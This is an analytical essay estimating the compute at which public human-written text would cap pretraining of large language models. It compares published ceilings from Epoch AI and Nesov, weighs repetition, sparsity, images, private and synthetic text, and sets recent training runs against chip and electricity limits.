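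The best filter by then may well be looser than RefinedWeb's, since Mohri and colleagues extrapolated only the choice between that filter and no filter. Their small samples also contained few duplicates, and they trained only dense models. If the best q does rise as text becomes scarce relative to compute, it would be higher when S is low, which is another reason to expect a negative correlation between q and S.

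### Repetition and tokens per parameter

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether repeating text raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best ratio fell from about 25 with fresh text to between 16 and 24 with repeated text. That drop of at most about a third is small compared with the 12-fold range for r.

The choice of ratio could have a larger effect on how much repetition a model tolerates. Chai and Xiong estimated the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

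passes = 2.7 × r^0.24

Here r is the number of processed tokens per parameter. The formula gives 5.5 passes at r = 20 and 10 at r = 240, so the corresponding multipliers are 3.3 and 5.5. On its own, raising r from 20 to 240 divides the ceiling by 12. If the developer also made the additional passes, the higher multiplier would raise the ceiling by a factor of 2.9, so the net reduction would be only about fourfold.

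However, this formula comes from dense models with up to 361 million parameters, and ratios above 100 are mainly relevant to sparse ones. Jha and colleagues found that sparse models tolerate less repetition. They trained models with 80 million active parameters on 20 tokens per active parameter and varied how much of the text was unique. The dense model did almost as well with eight passes as with fresh text, while the sparse models did clearly worse with four passes than with fresh text. The sparse models were better than the dense one with fresh text, but worse by 32 passes. Increasing the ratio from 20 to 80 tokens per active parameter did not visibly change these patterns.

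The damage depended on total parameters, including inactive ones. The dense model had 0.4 parameters per unique token at eight passes. Two of the sparse models, with 158 and 244 million total parameters, had 0.4 and 0.6 at four passes. So the damage began at a similar ratio in both kinds of model, although the sparse models had made only half as many passes.

At the ceiling, a dense model with r = 20 and m = 3.9 has about 0.2 parameters per unique token, which is well below that level. A sparse model with 240 tokens per active parameter and 30 times as many total as active parameters would have about 0.5. If this higher ratio reduced the sparse model's multiplier from 3.9 to 2, its ceiling would fall from 4.1e27 to 1.1e27 FLOP. This is the clearest case of a correlation that widens the interval, because the models that need the most text would also gain the least from repeating it.

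Better training methods could weaken that link. Jha and colleagues found that strong regularisation by masking, which randomly switches off parts of the model's output during training, kept sparse models ahead of dense ones even beyond 64 passes. No method they tried made repeated text as good as fresh text.

With a correlation of −0.5 between S and q and another of −0.5 between m and r, the interval is a factor of 18 either way, or 8e26 to 2.5e29 FLOP. The first correlation narrows the interval much more than the second widens it, so treating the inputs as independent probably overstates the uncertainty, but even this narrower interval spans a factor of about 300.

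### Why the published ceilings differ

Some published figures look similar even though their inputs differ widely. The table below lists the effective stock and the ratio behind each figure.

| Source | Effective tokens | Tokens per parameter | Ceiling (FLOP) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, compute-optimal | 400 trillion | 20 | 5e28 | Includes growth to 2028 |
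| Villalobos and colleagues, overtrained | About 316 trillion | 100 | 6e27 | Five times the usual ratio |
| Epoch AI, 2030 article | 500 trillion | 20 | 8e28 | Counts five passes in full |
| *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* | 2,000 trillion | 150 | 1.6e29 | Counts 20 passes in full |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 400 trillion | 240 | 4e27 | Assumes a very sparse model |

The highest figure in the table is from Nesov's post of October 2024. Nesov started with 100 trillion tokens of natural text, meaning text that is more useful to keep than to replace with repeats of better text. Repeating it 20 times gives 2,000 trillion tokens. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

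1. With a first guess of 100 tokens per parameter, the run takes 6 × (2e15)² / 100 = 2.4e29 FLOP.
2. Meta's measurements for Llama 3 gave a ratio of 41 at about 4e25 FLOP and an exponent b of 0.53. Extrapolating to 2.4e29 FLOP multiplies the ratio by 6,000^0.06, or about 1.7, which gives 70.
3. Nesov guessed that 20 repeats would double the best ratio, and rounded the result to 150.

The model then has 2e15 / 150 = 13.3 trillion active parameters, and training it takes

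6 × 13.3e12 × 2e15 = 1.6e29 FLOP

Nesov estimated that such a run would occupy 15 million of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months, in a system costing about $800 billion.

Nesov's ceiling is only 3.3 times the best-known figure, and both calculations start with roughly the same amount of unique usable text. But Nesov assumes five times as many effective tokens, which raises the ceiling 25-fold, and 7.5 times as many tokens per parameter, which lowers it 7.5-fold. These differences largely cancel. With Nesov's 2,000 trillion effective tokens and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling would be 1.2e30 FLOP. With 400 trillion effective tokens and Nesov's 150 tokens per parameter, it would be 6.4e27 FLOP.

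Counting 20 passes in full is also too generous, because they are worth only about 12 passes' worth of fresh text by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. An equivalent run, training the same model on 1,190 trillion fresh tokens, would take 9.5e28 FLOP, or about twice the best-known ceiling. The 1.6e29 FLOP figure is the compute of the actual run, including repeats.

Epoch AI mentions in a footnote to its 2030 article that sparse models might use up the text with a tenth of the compute or less. It left this out of its estimate because researchers had a poor understanding of how sparse models scale.

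Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* includes sparsity. Its ceiling is 4e27 FLOP, down from 1.6e29 FLOP in the October 2024 post. The smaller number of tokens lowers the ceiling 25-fold and the higher ratio lowers it another 1.6-fold, which accounts for the whole drop.

The calculations start with broadly similar amounts of usable text, and none of the differences between them comes from a new count of web pages. They differ mainly in how they treat repetition and tokens per parameter, so the spread of published figures reflects little of the largest source of uncertainty, the size of the raw stock.

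## What the ceiling leaves out, and where current runs stand

The text ceiling applies only to pretraining on public human-written text. A developer can exceed it by training the model further on text that the model writes itself, or by pretraining on images, private text or the output of other models. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about a fiftieth of the best-known ceiling, 5e28 FLOP, and nearly a quarter of Nesov's ceiling for a very sparse model, 4e27 FLOP.

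### Text the model writes itself

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. Tests or another model score the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. (Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.) The scaling laws behind the ceiling predict pretraining loss, so they do not account for RL.

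Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the model writes G tokens and trains on all of them, the total compute is

C = 6ND + 8NG

RL therefore takes as much compute as pretraining when G is three quarters of D. Pretraining a model with 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens takes 4.8e28 FLOP. Generating 300 trillion tokens with that model and training it on them would bring the total to 9.6e28 FLOP, and the only extra human text would be the tasks. The actual compute per token varies, because developers may discard some attempts before training, and using a model to score attempts adds compute.

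There is little evidence on how large RL's share is now. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that this total includes RL. RL therefore took less than 1e26 FLOP for each of those models, but its share can't be calculated from the total alone.

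In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. That would mean 27 trillion tokens and 7.3e25 FLOP of pretraining, leaving at most 2.7e25 FLOP for RL, or 27% of the total. With that much compute, the model could write and learn from 7.5 trillion tokens. But Nesov chose these numbers to fit the new limit, so they are weak evidence about the split between pretraining and RL. There is even less evidence about the split for Astra. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "so much" of its compute goes into safety and alignment, which could include some RL.

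### Images, video and audio

In its 2030 article, Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Adding these to the stock of text requires estimating how many text tokens an image is worth.

The most compact image encoder that Epoch AI considered represents a small image with 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 possibilities conveys up to 11 bits of information, while a typical text vocabulary of 65,536 allows 16 bits. The image is therefore equivalent to

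32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

Epoch AI counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens. Together, the 20 trillion images and seconds of video add 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounded to 400 trillion. It expected audio to add only 50 to 100 trillion more.

The exchange rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Another encoder uses the equivalent of about 290 text tokens per image, and Epoch AI considered a rate as low as 2. The table adds images and video to 500 trillion tokens of text. Like the 2030 article, it treats the effective stock as equal to the raw stock, and it assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

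| Tokens per image or second of video | Added tokens | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 7.5e28 |
| 2 | 40 trillion | 8.7e28 |
| 22 | 440 trillion | 2.7e29 |
| 290 | 5,800 trillion | 1.2e31 |

At Epoch AI's central estimate of 22 tokens per image, images come to 220 trillion tokens, less than half the stock of text, and images and video together raise the ceiling only 3.5-fold. Epoch AI also wrote that images and video might each contribute as much as text, allowing runs ten times larger than with text alone, but a tenfold increase would take about 54 tokens per image.

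The exchange rate also measures information rather than usefulness. A model could learn a lot about what car parks look like without getting better at writing or reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledged that research on transfer between kinds of data was scarce and that images and video might do little for reasoning. At the time, datasets for models that handle both text and images were 10 to 40% image data, so a developer who used the full stock of images and video would be training on a very different mixture.

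The contribution of speech is easier to estimate because developers can transcribe it. Epoch AI estimated that typical speech contains 2 to 13 tokens per second. If those 10 trillion seconds of video contained continuous speech, transcripts would supply 20 to 130 trillion tokens. Even the upper figure would raise the ceiling by only about 60%, and many videos contain no speech.

### The range for 2030

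After allowing for growth, quality, repetition and the exchange rate, Epoch AI estimated that data of all kinds would support runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP by 2030. The article gives two versions of the token range behind this. At 20 tokens per parameter they imply:

| Version | Effective tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| In the data section | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion | 6.1e28 to 1.6e32 |
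| In the summary | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion | 4.8e28 to 1.2e32 |

The first version rounds to both ends of the published range. The second would round to 5e28 and 1e32, so it seems to be a rounded form of the first that was not used in the calculation.

Epoch AI also gave an example that reaches the top of the range. It assumes 2 quadrillion tokens of text plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If the stock doubles by 2030, filters remove 80% and the model makes ten passes over the rest, the result is 24 quadrillion tokens, counting every pass in full. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes over a dataset are worth only as much as fresh data 7.8 times its size, which lowers the total to about 19 quadrillion tokens and the compute to 1.1e32 FLOP.

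The whole range also assumes a dense model. At 240 tokens per active parameter, it would run from about 5e27 to 1.3e31 FLOP.

### Private text and copyright

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion tokens. That would put about 2,600 trillion outside the indexed web, mostly on closed platforms. A company with access to a fifth of that text could add about as much raw text as the indexed web contains. If the added text were of the same quality, the company's compute ceiling would quadruple. If only 5% of it were usable, the ceiling would rise by a little under 60%.

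Access is the main obstacle to training on private text. Several companies hold this text, and a company that trains on its users' messages risks its model memorising them and repeating them to strangers. The large estimates of private text are therefore poor guides to how much any one developer could use.

Copyright could reduce the public stock too. Epoch AI doubted that it would remove much text overall, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI had already made deals with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. But the text lost would mostly be books and reputable news, which may be more valuable per token than the average web page.

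### Synthetic text

Developers can also pretrain on synthetic text, meaning text that models have written or rephrased. Its supply has no fixed size, but generating it takes compute.

Epoch AI considered a new model trained with ten times the compute of the model that writes its text. To make the text good enough, the older model reasons step by step, which multiplies the cost of writing by ten. In earlier research, step-by-step reasoning had improved output by about as much as ten times more training compute. If both models are compute-optimal and the new one has N parameters, the older one has N/√10. Writing D tokens then takes

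2 × (N/√10) × 10 × D = 6.3ND

which is almost the same as the 6ND needed to train the new model on them. Synthetic text would therefore roughly double the cost of a run, so training a 5e28 FLOP model entirely on such text would take about 1e29 FLOP in all. That is a modest price for escaping the text ceiling, if the text is good enough.

It is much less certain whether model-generated text would be good enough. Developers can run a program to test it, or check the steps of a proof, and discard the failures. They have no comparable check for most essays or historical claims, and Epoch AI warned that quality may stop improving when the checks are unreliable. Training on too much model output can also make later models worse, a problem known as model collapse. Rephrasing a text adds no new facts, so it is better thought of as a way to get more from each repeat, which would raise m and leave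 S unchanged.

Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment supports this more limited use, though only at a very small scale. In it, a small model learned partly from text generated by an ensemble. Frontier developers may already do something similar. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov suggested that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from its larger Mythos 5, but that is a guess about one company's methods. Epoch AI left synthetic text out of its range for 2030.

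### How large current runs are

In October 2026 the *New York Times* put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (1e27) operations, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The newspaper put OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, at 18 quintillion (1.8e19). Parekh describes the increase as 50-million-fold, which would make Astra's total about 9e26 FLOP.

The hardware makes 9e26 FLOP plausible. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which took 4e25 FLOP, in 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. At that rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would take 260 days to reach 9e26 FLOP. The same number of faster B200s would take about 150 days, based on Nesov's 2024 figures.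 If the 9e26 FLOP includes RL, Astra's pretraining used less.

Astra is also close to the trend that Epoch AI described in 2024, when the largest runs used around 5e25 FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. Two years of growth at that rate gives 8e26 FLOP.

Anthropic's runs seem to have been smaller. McCandlish's statement covered most of the year's Claude models, but not all, so some may have been larger. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed 3e26 FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and about 1.5e27 for its next large pretraining run, which the company had delayed to January 2027.

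A shortage of chips doesn't explain why most of those models took less than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models corresponds to about 25,000 H100s, which would cost $750 million to buy at the $30,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That spending had to cover more than one training run, but the company could have afforded a larger run.

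There is no sign yet that a lack of text has stopped pretraining from improving. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in late 2026, and the charts Kaplan presents show losses falling at both companies. 机器之心 reported that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors. These curves don't show how much of the progress came from more text or compute. Nesov estimated that better pretraining methods in 2026 were equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute, so losses could have fallen considerably even with the same text.

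### How much text those runs need

Solving the compute formula for D gives D = √(rC/6). The table applies this to the runs above at three ratios: the rule of thumb, Nesov's revised guess for Opus, and Nesov's highest ratio for sparse models.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at r = 20 | Tokens at r = 60 | Tokens at r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1e26 | 18 trillion | 32 trillion | 63 trillion |
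| Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 | 3e26 | 32 trillion | 55 trillion | 110 trillion |
| About the size of GPT-6 Astra | 1e27 | 58 trillion | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next run | 1.5e27 | 71 trillion | 122 trillion | 245 trillion |

The largest disclosed datasets mentioned so far are Qwen 3's, at 36 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout's, at 40 trillion. Either would be enough for most of the 2026 Claude models at 60 tokens per parameter. For a run the size of Astra, 40 trillion tokens would be about 30% short at r = 20. At r = 240, that run would need about 200 trillion tokens, while five passes over a 40-trillion-token dataset would be worth only about 180 trillion under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

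The disclosed datasets are weak evidence about the text that frontier developers hold, because they come from much smaller runs. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout each took between 4e24 and 5e24 FLOP, around 1/200 of the compute used for Astra. A developer with more compute could have collected more text.

In the central case, the 100 trillion unique usable tokens would cover a 1e27 FLOP run in one pass at r = 60, or in a little over two passes at r = 240. So public text can still supply today's largest runs, but a very sparse model of Astra's size would already have to repeat some of it.

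Real runs may also use more text than the table shows. Nesov suspects that both companies continue pretraining existing models between major releases, which would leave a model that started with a compute-optimal ratio overtrained.

Chips can do more FLOP in the same time with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, because each operation is faster but still counts as one FLOP. Nesov had previously expected a 2027 frontier run of 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The newer guess of 1.5e27 assumes 16-bit. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit, so the change of format alone accounts for about the whole difference. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, four times as many FLOP means twice as many tokens, so the same data centre could run short of text sooner if its developer switched to 8-bit training.

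### Which limit comes first

The table sets the text ceilings beside the physical limits that Epoch AI estimated for 2030. The text rows use 400 trillion effective tokens.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Public text, sparse model (50 to 240 tokens per active parameter) | 4e27 to 2e28 |
| Public text, dense model at r = 20 | 5e28 |
| Text, images, video and audio | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Electricity for one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
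| Electricity for a network across the United States | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Connections between data centres | 3e29 to 2e31 |
| Delays inside the computers | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint and chips the second, but it counted images, video and audio as data. With public text alone, the supply of text is the first constraint. Which constraint comes first depends largely on whether images can substitute for text. If each image counts as 22 tokens, the central estimate of the data limit is about 2.7e29 FLOP, slightly above the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible overall. If images don't improve language ability at all, the limit for a dense model is only a quarter of that 2e29 FLOP.

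Epoch AI's estimate for electricity starts from Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,000 chips and needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times longer. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. By the same method, a 5e28 FLOP run would need 1.4 gigawatts, within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI thought likely for a single campus. A company could therefore power a run at the text ceiling without connecting data centres across the country. The supply of electricity is also easier to expand than the supply of human writing. Epoch AI thought a developer could add a lot of generating capacity with three to five years' notice, for about 40% of the cost of the chips.

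Chip production has grown roughly as Epoch AI assumed. It expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30 to 100% annually and the speed of new chips by 44%, so the computing capacity added each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the actual rate at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total installed capacity has grown faster, and Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts that rate at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Part of that growth reflects a surge in 2023. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

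These rates allow a rough estimate of when the largest runs would reach each text ceiling, starting from 9e26 FLOP in September 2026:

| Text ceiling | Fourfold growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP (240 tokens per active parameter) | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 2e28 FLOP (about 50) | End of 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 5e28 FLOP (dense model, 20) | Summer 2029 | Early 2031 |

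The first date could come sooner. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of plans to bring four times as much hardware online as OpenAI used for Astra. If those chips were equally fast and trained one model for the same length of time, they could do about 3.6e27 FLOP, almost exactly the lowest ceiling in the table. A developer might instead use the chips for RL or to serve customers, or choose a less sparse model.

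Chips are a tighter constraint in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The chip limit in the 2030 article has a median of 9e29 FLOP and assumes that one company controls roughly a quarter of the world's supply. A company with a quarter of China's share would have about a tenth as many chips, enough for 9e28 FLOP. That would still exceed the 5e28 FLOP ceiling, so a Chinese developer training mainly on public text could also run short of text before chips.
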